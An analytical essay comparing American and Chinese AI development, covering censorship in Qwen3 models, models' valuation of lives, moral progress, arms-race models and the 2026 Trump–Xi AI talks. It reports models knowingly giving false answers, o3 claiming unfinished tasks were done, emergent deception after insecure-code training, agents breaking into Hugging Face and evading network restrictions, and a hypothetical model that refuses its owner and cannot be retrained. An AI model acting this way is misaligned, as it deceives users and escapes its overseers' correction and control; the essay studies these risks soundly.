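A user can see that a refusal leaves something out, but has no such sign with a confident false answer. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but sometimes answered the same questions correctly, so they had evidently learned the facts. When the researchers asked a model to check its own answers, it was also good at picking out the false ones.

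These results show that censorship can train a model to state things that conflict with what it has learned. American models sometimes do this for other reasons. Casademunt and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't done. The Qwen3 results don't measure how often the model gives false answers in general, because the researchers started with 960 questions and kept those that produced the least accurate answers.

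Dishonesty about Tiananmen would be much more worrying if it spread to medicine or engineering. Training the Qwen3 models to be honest about unrelated subjects made them more truthful about the censored ones, though it didn't remove every falsehood. If honesty carries over between subjects, dishonesty might too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

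In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1 normally wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time, but did so 27% of the time when the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that political training might have accidentally caused the increase. The broader claim that censorship makes models generally deceptive is plausible but unproven, because nobody has compared two otherwise identical models, one with censorship training and one without, on a broad range of ordinary tasks.

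### Whose lives do models value?

If AI ever helps to divide medicine or aid between countries, it will matter whether it values their people equally. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by making models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, including various numbers of lives saved in different countries. They then worked out what values would best explain the choices. For *N* lives in a given country, the formula was:

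value = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *a* measures how much the model responds to the number of people, and *b* measures how much it favours that country. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Its choices also ranked Chinese lives above American lives, and Pakistani lives above both. So a leading American model did not favour Americans, and probably no one at OpenAI chose this ranking.

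The ten-to-one figure is less reliable than it looks. If *a* is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their people is e^(difference in *b* / *a*). If the difference in *b* is 1.15, the rate is about ten to one when *a* is 0.5, but only about three to one when *a* is 1. A model with a fairly mild preference can therefore seem extremely prejudiced if its answers depend little on the number of people. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' answers to questions about values changed a good deal with the format of the question.

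Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values became more alike as the models became more capable, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. Chinese companies also train their models on American models' answers, a practice called distillation, which should have a similar effect. On subjects that Beijing doesn't censor, Chinese and American AI may have quite similar values.

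### From chatbots to governments

A chatbot's answers are weak evidence about how a future state would behave, because they mainly show what a company lets the public see. China's rules exempt systems that companies don't offer to the public, and the American order exempts national-security systems. A police force or an army could therefore use AI trained very differently from public chatbots.

Anyone who has a model's parameters can also retrain it, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. The Chinese government could likewise retrain Llama to remove liberal opinions. Even without retraining, an aligned system could explain press freedom very well to a student and also help the police identify a journalist's sources.

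The refusals are better evidence of what each government demands from companies today. China's demands fit how it treats its own citizens, so they add little new information about the regime beyond showing that it wants the same limits in a new technology. They also show that some of the censorship can reach foreigners even if Beijing doesn't aim it at them.

A model's own values would matter much more if it could refuse an order from its owner and nobody could retrain it. That would protect people from a bad government, but it would also prevent a good one from correcting the model's mistakes. If British engineers had built such a model in 1750 and trained it on the respectable opinions of the day, it might have defended the slave trade indefinitely.

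### A comfortable future or a better one?

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* (October 2025), Oscar Delaney prefers American leadership mainly because he thinks open societies are better at noticing moral mistakes. In his view, a Chinese-led future might be comfortable but, without further moral progress, would probably lose most of its possible value. Over recent centuries, people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, and Delaney expects more such changes, perhaps including concern for conscious computer programs. He thinks the argument could hold even if there are no moral truths, since more people might endorse the results of a broader debate.

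The argument depends heavily on how much better the best future would be than a comfortable one. Let the best future have a value of 1 and a comfortable one a value of *c*. If *p* is the chance of reaching the best future and the only alternative is a comfortable one, the expected value is:

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10% under American leadership and 2% under Chinese leadership. If *c* is 0.01, the American-led future is worth 0.109 and the Chinese-led one 0.030, so the choice matters a great deal. If *c* is 0.8, the two futures are worth 0.82 and 0.80, and people might reasonably care more about avoiding a war. Delaney thinks the difference between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be enormous, because a civilisation that spread through space might contain trillions of beings.

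His evidence that the West is better at moral change is weaker. His impression is that most moral innovation began there, but he acknowledges that the Soviet Union was arguably ahead of the West in employing women. One commenter mentioned Mohism, an ancient Chinese philosophy that judged actions by their consequences and emphasised human equality more than 2,000 years before utilitarianism. Delaney also cites a ranking of 24 countries in which China came last for charitable giving, at 0.03% of GDP compared with 1.44% in the United States, though he gives it little weight. Chinese people often expect families or the state to do what charities do elsewhere.

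His comparison with Taiwan is better evidence, because it helps separate the effects of Chinese culture from those of CCP rule. In 2019 Taiwan became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage, after years of campaigning and a ruling by its constitutional court. On the mainland, gay-rights groups have closed under official pressure. But Taiwan is richer than the mainland and has depended on American support for decades, so its system of government may not explain the whole difference.

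The refusal experiments also give Delaney some support. Moral change has often required people to organise. In 1792, about 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested were least helpful with this kind of activity, at least when it concerned China. If people came to rely on AI to write, translate and plan, such refusals could slow a reform movement even if the police arrested no one.

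The advantage is less clear for animals. Delaney thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to them, but he concedes that American factory farming is awful. A commenter suggested that China might adopt alternatives to meat faster, because they are politically charged in the United States. Florida banned the sale of meat grown from animal cells in 2024, and several other states followed. China's farming plan for 2021 to 2025 listed such meat among the technologies to develop. A government can sometimes reduce suffering for practical reasons, without anyone changing their moral views.

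Another commenter objected that Delaney treated the CCP's present values as permanent, although Chinese leaders' worldview had changed several times in a century. Delaney replied that rulers could use superintelligence to lock in their values. That is a fair answer, but American rulers could do the same. If a few people controlled everything, their willingness to question their own beliefs might matter more than their country of origin.

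### Harmful beliefs and the survey on hell

In reply to the essay, Wei Dai pointed out that the West also has more than its share of beliefs that Delaney would find abhorrent. Some Western religious traditions teach that certain acts, or even thoughts, deserve eternal punishment. A superintelligence that faithfully served people with such beliefs might try to inflict it. Wei Dai also feared that after AGI, Western subcultures might break away into self-sufficient communities or space colonies with vast computing power and their own rules. If one of them chose to torture conscious programs, it might be impossible to stop.

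This makes the West's variety a risk as well as an advantage. Suppose a future could also be as bad as the best one is good, with a value of −1, and that its chance is 9% under American leadership and 1% under Chinese leadership. If *c* stays at 0.01 and the chances of the best future are unchanged, the expected values are about 0.018 under American leadership and 0.020 under Chinese leadership. These chances are also invented, but they show how someone could accept Delaney's whole argument about moral progress and still lean slightly towards China, as Wei Dai does.

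David Althaus and Clare Harris surveyed people in several countries, including China and the United States, about whether they would create a system that made people who deserved it feel unbearable pain forever. About 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such ideas, compared with 10% to 14% of Americans. If these figures are right, the risk Wei Dai described counts against a Chinese-led future too, even though most Chinese people have no religion.

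Wei Dai doubted the data because one table implied that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal, unbearable pain. Althaus explained that this table covered an unfiltered sample of 2,980 people, including many who hadn't paid attention. The main results used only 1,084 people, after the researchers removed those who failed two attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly, gave an impossible birth year or badly contradicted themselves. A quarter of the remaining Chinese respondents still thought at least 10% of humanity deserved such pain.

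Wei Dai replied that if Chinese participants had been more careless, the ones who passed the checks were probably more careless too. Harris answered that careless people would rarely meet the definition of a consistent endorser, which required agreeing that hell should exist, choosing "forever" from 11 possible durations, and saying that at least 1% of people deserved it. She also found that the proportion hardly changed when she included everyone who had failed the checks.

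Harris's reply addresses only random clicking, which would select "forever" one time in 11, or about 9%, and so couldn't produce a figure of 16% by itself. But "forever" was the last option on the list, so people who tended to agree with every statement and pick the most extreme answer could also produce a high figure. Agreement with the individual statements was higher in China and other non-Western countries.

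The difference between the two countries could also be due to chance. If each sample had about 200 people, the margin of error for each figure would be around five percentage points, roughly as large as the gap between them. The survey is weak evidence that Chinese people are more punitive than Americans, but better evidence that a worrying minority exists in both countries. The respondents were also members of the public, whose views would influence AI much more in a country where they could still vote.

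## If one country is preferable, does that justify racing to put it ahead?

Someone who prefers an American-led future still has to decide how much risk to accept to make it more likely. Racing here means giving up caution for speed, for example by cutting safety tests short, blocking regulation or rushing AI into the armed forces. Export controls can also widen the American lead, but they do it by slowing China, so they don't have to make American companies less careful.

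### What racing has to buy

Suppose someone scores an American-led outcome at 80, a Chinese-led one at 40 and loss of control at 0. Without a race, there is a 10% risk of loss of control, and a 70% chance that America leads if people stay in control. With *r* for the risk, *p* for the chance that America leads, and *A* and *C* for the two countries' scores, the expected score is:

(1 − *r*) × (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*)

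This comes to 0.9 × 68, or 61.2. Now suppose that racing raises America's chance of leading to 80%. The 68 becomes 72, and the expected score falls back to 61.2 once the risk of loss of control reaches 15%. Racing therefore pays only if it adds less than five percentage points of risk. The numbers are invented, but they show which assumptions matter:

| Assumption | Most extra risk worth accepting |
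|---|---|
| As above | 5 points |
| Chinese-led outcome scores 70 | 1.2 points |
| Chinese-led outcome scores 0 | 11.3 points |
| Racing raises America's chance only to 72% | 1 point |
| Risk of loss of control starts at 90% | 0.6 points |

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. In this model, adding ten percentage points to that risk makes sense only to someone who scores a Chinese-led future below about 7, barely better than losing control.

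The row with a two-point gain may be the most realistic, since most proposed policies would change the gap between the countries by only a few months. If a nuclear war also scores 0, any extra chance of one uses up part of the same allowance.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. A country with "a healthy lead" could "cash in" part of it by doing extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment. A developer 12 months ahead could stop for six months and still finish first, while one a month ahead would lose its lead. Anthropic's *2028* similarly claims that close competition makes developers less careful. If they are right, getting ahead might not require a trade-off with safety.

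Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also feel some enmity, *e*, toward each other. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

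When two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by *d*, the follower can overtake a leader that has chosen safety *s* only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it values the outcome at (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* − *d* is larger than that, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to *d*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

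With a lead of *d* = 0.3 and enmity of *e* = 1, the leader can't raise its safety above 0.3 without inviting a challenge, so the chance of disaster is at least 70%. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would allow the leader to cut that chance to 40%. A larger lead allows more safety in this model, but a country that gained its lead by making its rival more hostile could lose the whole benefit.

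In ChinAI, Ding cites the same paper to question whether a large American lead would be safer. He quotes its finding that, when teams know only their own skill, adding teams increases the danger if skill matters little but reduces it if skill matters a lot. That finding is about the number of teams rather than the size of the lead, so it gives his doubt only limited support.

A better objection is that American AI companies are also competing with each other. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Several of its closest competitors are American, so a wider gap between the United States and China wouldn't give it that lead. Someone would have to make the American companies all use the time gained from the national lead to work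 on safety.

Aschenbrenner hoped that Washington would use its lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume that China wouldn't start a preventive war and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. They say he also assumes Washington would make safety a priority, and they warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

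Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) supported a gentler version, an "entente" in which democracies get ahead together and share the benefits with other countries that cooperate. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns against building superintelligence, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the entente would be racing towards something it couldn't control. He argued that, unlike in an arms race, everyone would lose if anyone finished. He wanted each government to restrain its own companies for its own protection and to compete over limited AI tools instead.

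The dispute is mostly about the size of *r*, the risk of losing control. If *r* starts at 90%, raising America's chance of leading from 70% to 80% increases the expected score by about 6%, while cutting *r* to 80% doubles the score. Tegmark's alternative also has a weakness, because a government will restrain itself out of self-interest only if it shares his pessimism. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence will see its rival's restraint as an opportunity.

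### Would the trailing country attack?

A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack before that happens. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that such an attack would come soon. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

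The fear can be dangerous even if it isn't justified. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence, but leaders who doubted this might still fire early in a crisis. AI capabilities are also harder to compare than missile counts, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis.

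This complicates Aschenbrenner's argument. A larger lead gives the leading country more time to work on safety, but it also makes the trailing country more afraid, so the danger of attack would be greatest when the race seemed to be going well for the leader.

### Which country would slow down?

The CCP's fear of losing power might make it the more cautious developer. Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, made roughly this argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has argued that neither Beijing nor Washington wants AI to take over, so the two governments could cooperate on preventing that even while they compete on everything else.

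Beijing has already let other priorities slow its AI companies, for example by telling them to hold off buying Nvidia's H200 chips. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) describes a formal system of AI regulation in China and a largely reactive approach in Washington. But he thinks Beijing has no intention of slowing down in response to American companies' worries about their own models. China's models still trail America's, so its leaders haven't yet had to choose between stopping and staying in front.

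The party also has to find out that something is wrong. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus, and he died of Covid-19 weeks later. An engineer who noticed an AI deceiving its developers could report it privately to the party, but a manager who had promised results would have good reason to suppress the report. The engineer could also be imprisoned for going to the press.

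China's rules on software vulnerabilities show how unreliable an official channel can be. Companies must report flaws to the government, but a study quoted by ChinAI found the rules unclear about who must report and how serious a flaw has to be. The study also raised doubts about whether the ministry could handle so many reports.

Americans find out more about AI incidents than people in China do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in, and METR, an independent research group, published its own investigation. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September, after another agent evaded its network restrictions, the company announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier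 training for several weeks.

These pauses show that American companies will sometimes give up speed, but each company decided for itself when to stop. No federal law prevents them from restarting too soon, and the White House accord of September is voluntary. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI in general.) Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump has since said he is open to "reasonable" rules, but not to ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

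Some American politicians want much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that people might not keep control of superintelligence. She can say this publicly and campaign on it, but the president can veto any bill Congress passes.

So the CCP could stop a dangerous project more easily, while Americans are more likely to learn that one needs stopping. It's hard to say which matters more, but it may affect the case for racing less than people expect. If the risk of losing control were 10% under American leadership and 20% under Chinese leadership, the most extra risk worth accepting in the model above would rise from 5 points to 5.6. If the two risks were reversed, it would fall to 3.9. Changing the score for a Chinese-led future makes a much bigger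 difference.

### What the laboratories publish

American companies publish more about safety than Chinese ones, though even the best get mediocre grades. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, asks independent experts to grade companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety policies and openness. In July 2025 they gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. The two Chinese companies they graded, Zhipu and DeepSeek, both failed. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is as capable as people.

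The grades partly reflect differences in what companies publish. Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary policies, and the institute acknowledged that they need them less because the government already regulates AI. Government laboratories in China also do some of this work. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control.

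A published policy is also weak evidence that a company can control its models. OpenAI had one of the best grades, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face a year later. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse is better evidence of a difference in practice, because CAISI tested the models themselves. Still, people can copy good safety work only if someone publishes it, and at present it is mostly American companies that do.

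### How rivalry affects rights at home

American companies and officials often use competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". He quotes JD Vance's warning in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and OpenAI's statement that the CCP is "determined to overtake us by 2030".

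That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters said that without it America would lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again describing a race with America's adversaries. Some of the state laws at risk protect people from discrimination by algorithms or protect employees who report dangers, so removing them would weaken some of the rights that are supposed to make American leadership preferable.

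Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country more secure only if technological leads last, rules slow companies down considerably, and the extra speed is worth more than the lost protection. He doubts all three. His evidence that leads don't last is weaker than it looks, because the gap he says shrank from 9% to 2% is in test scores, not months. Much of the research he cites on whether rules slow companies down concerns environmental rules, which seem to have had little effect on competitiveness. Rules might hurt AI companies more if a few months really were decisive.

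But many safeguards would cause little delay. If a law delayed every release by a month for testing while research on the next model continued, America's lead would shrink by about a month in total, not by a month with every model. That seems a small loss from an eight-month lead. A law that stopped the research itself would reduce the lead much more.

Rivalry also leads governments to suspect people because of where they come from. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated researchers for hiding links to China. Many of the cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose charges prosecutors dropped after a year. Chinese authorities widened the definition of espionage in 2023 and have reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

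Rivalry's effect isn't always bad. Mary Dudziak's *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) describes how competition with the Soviet Union gave American presidents a reason to oppose racial segregation, which was embarrassing the country abroad. In 1952 the Justice Department made this argument to the Supreme Court in the case that ended legal segregation in schools. But the same rivalry also helped Senator Joseph McCarthy ruin people's careers by accusing them of communism. Competing with China might encourage Americans to live up to their ideals if the contest were over which country treats people better, but a race to build AI faster gives them little reason to.

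### The talks between Trump and Xi

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

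A channel could be very useful in a case like the Hugging Face attack. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese power network by accident, Beijing might reasonably take it for an attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. But Beijing would still have to believe the explanation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, asking whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end.

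Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported Xi's more general view that the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control".

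Bessent's version is broader but vaguer than the statement Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approved a machine's list of targets in a few seconds might satisfy the wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

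Both governments are still competing. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In September, Pete Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous warfare. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters that the two countries would have "joint guardrails", then added that "whoever wins SI wins". He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

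### What a negotiated balance would require

A balance would have to prevent either country from secretly gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The governments might limit the largest training runs or how far AI may automate AI research. Each would need to know roughly how many advanced chips the other had and what its biggest data centres were doing. Inspectors would have to catch a violation before the violator got too far ahead to stop.

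Chips could help with this if they had built-in ways to report their use. ChinAI warns that tighter export controls may undermine the cooperation that such a system would need. Tighter controls also encourage China to buy smuggled chips and make its own, and inspectors would find both harder to count. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually, so an agreement based on counting chips would only delay the problem.

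The countries would also have to agree on what counts as balanced. An equal limit on computing power would require the United States to give up its roughly 16-fold advantage, while a limit that preserved today's ratio would require China to accept staying permanently behind. The great powers faced a similar problem in 1922, when they limited their battleships to a ratio of five each for the United States and Britain to three for Japan. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

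The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, as saying that an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Smaller steps could still help. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment research for the same reason. Sharing it wouldn't require inspections, though some of the research might also make a rival's AI more useful as a weapon.

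A person can use the same scores to compare a negotiated balance with racing. If an agreement cut the risk of losing control from 10% to 5%, it would be better than the starting position for anyone who scored the resulting balance above about 64. Someone who gives an American-led future 80 and a Chinese-led one 40 might reasonably score a balance above or below that, because it would protect foreigners from domination by either power but would probably leave more people under the CCP than a complete American victory would.

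A treaty on superintelligence and military AI would not necessarily protect Chinese or American citizens from their own governments. It could leave both countries' police free to use all other AI. Each government would also have an interest in the other's stability, since a revolution or a disputed election could put the agreement at risk. People who wanted the treaty to protect rights too would have to ask for limits on domestic surveillance, which neither government has offered in these talks.
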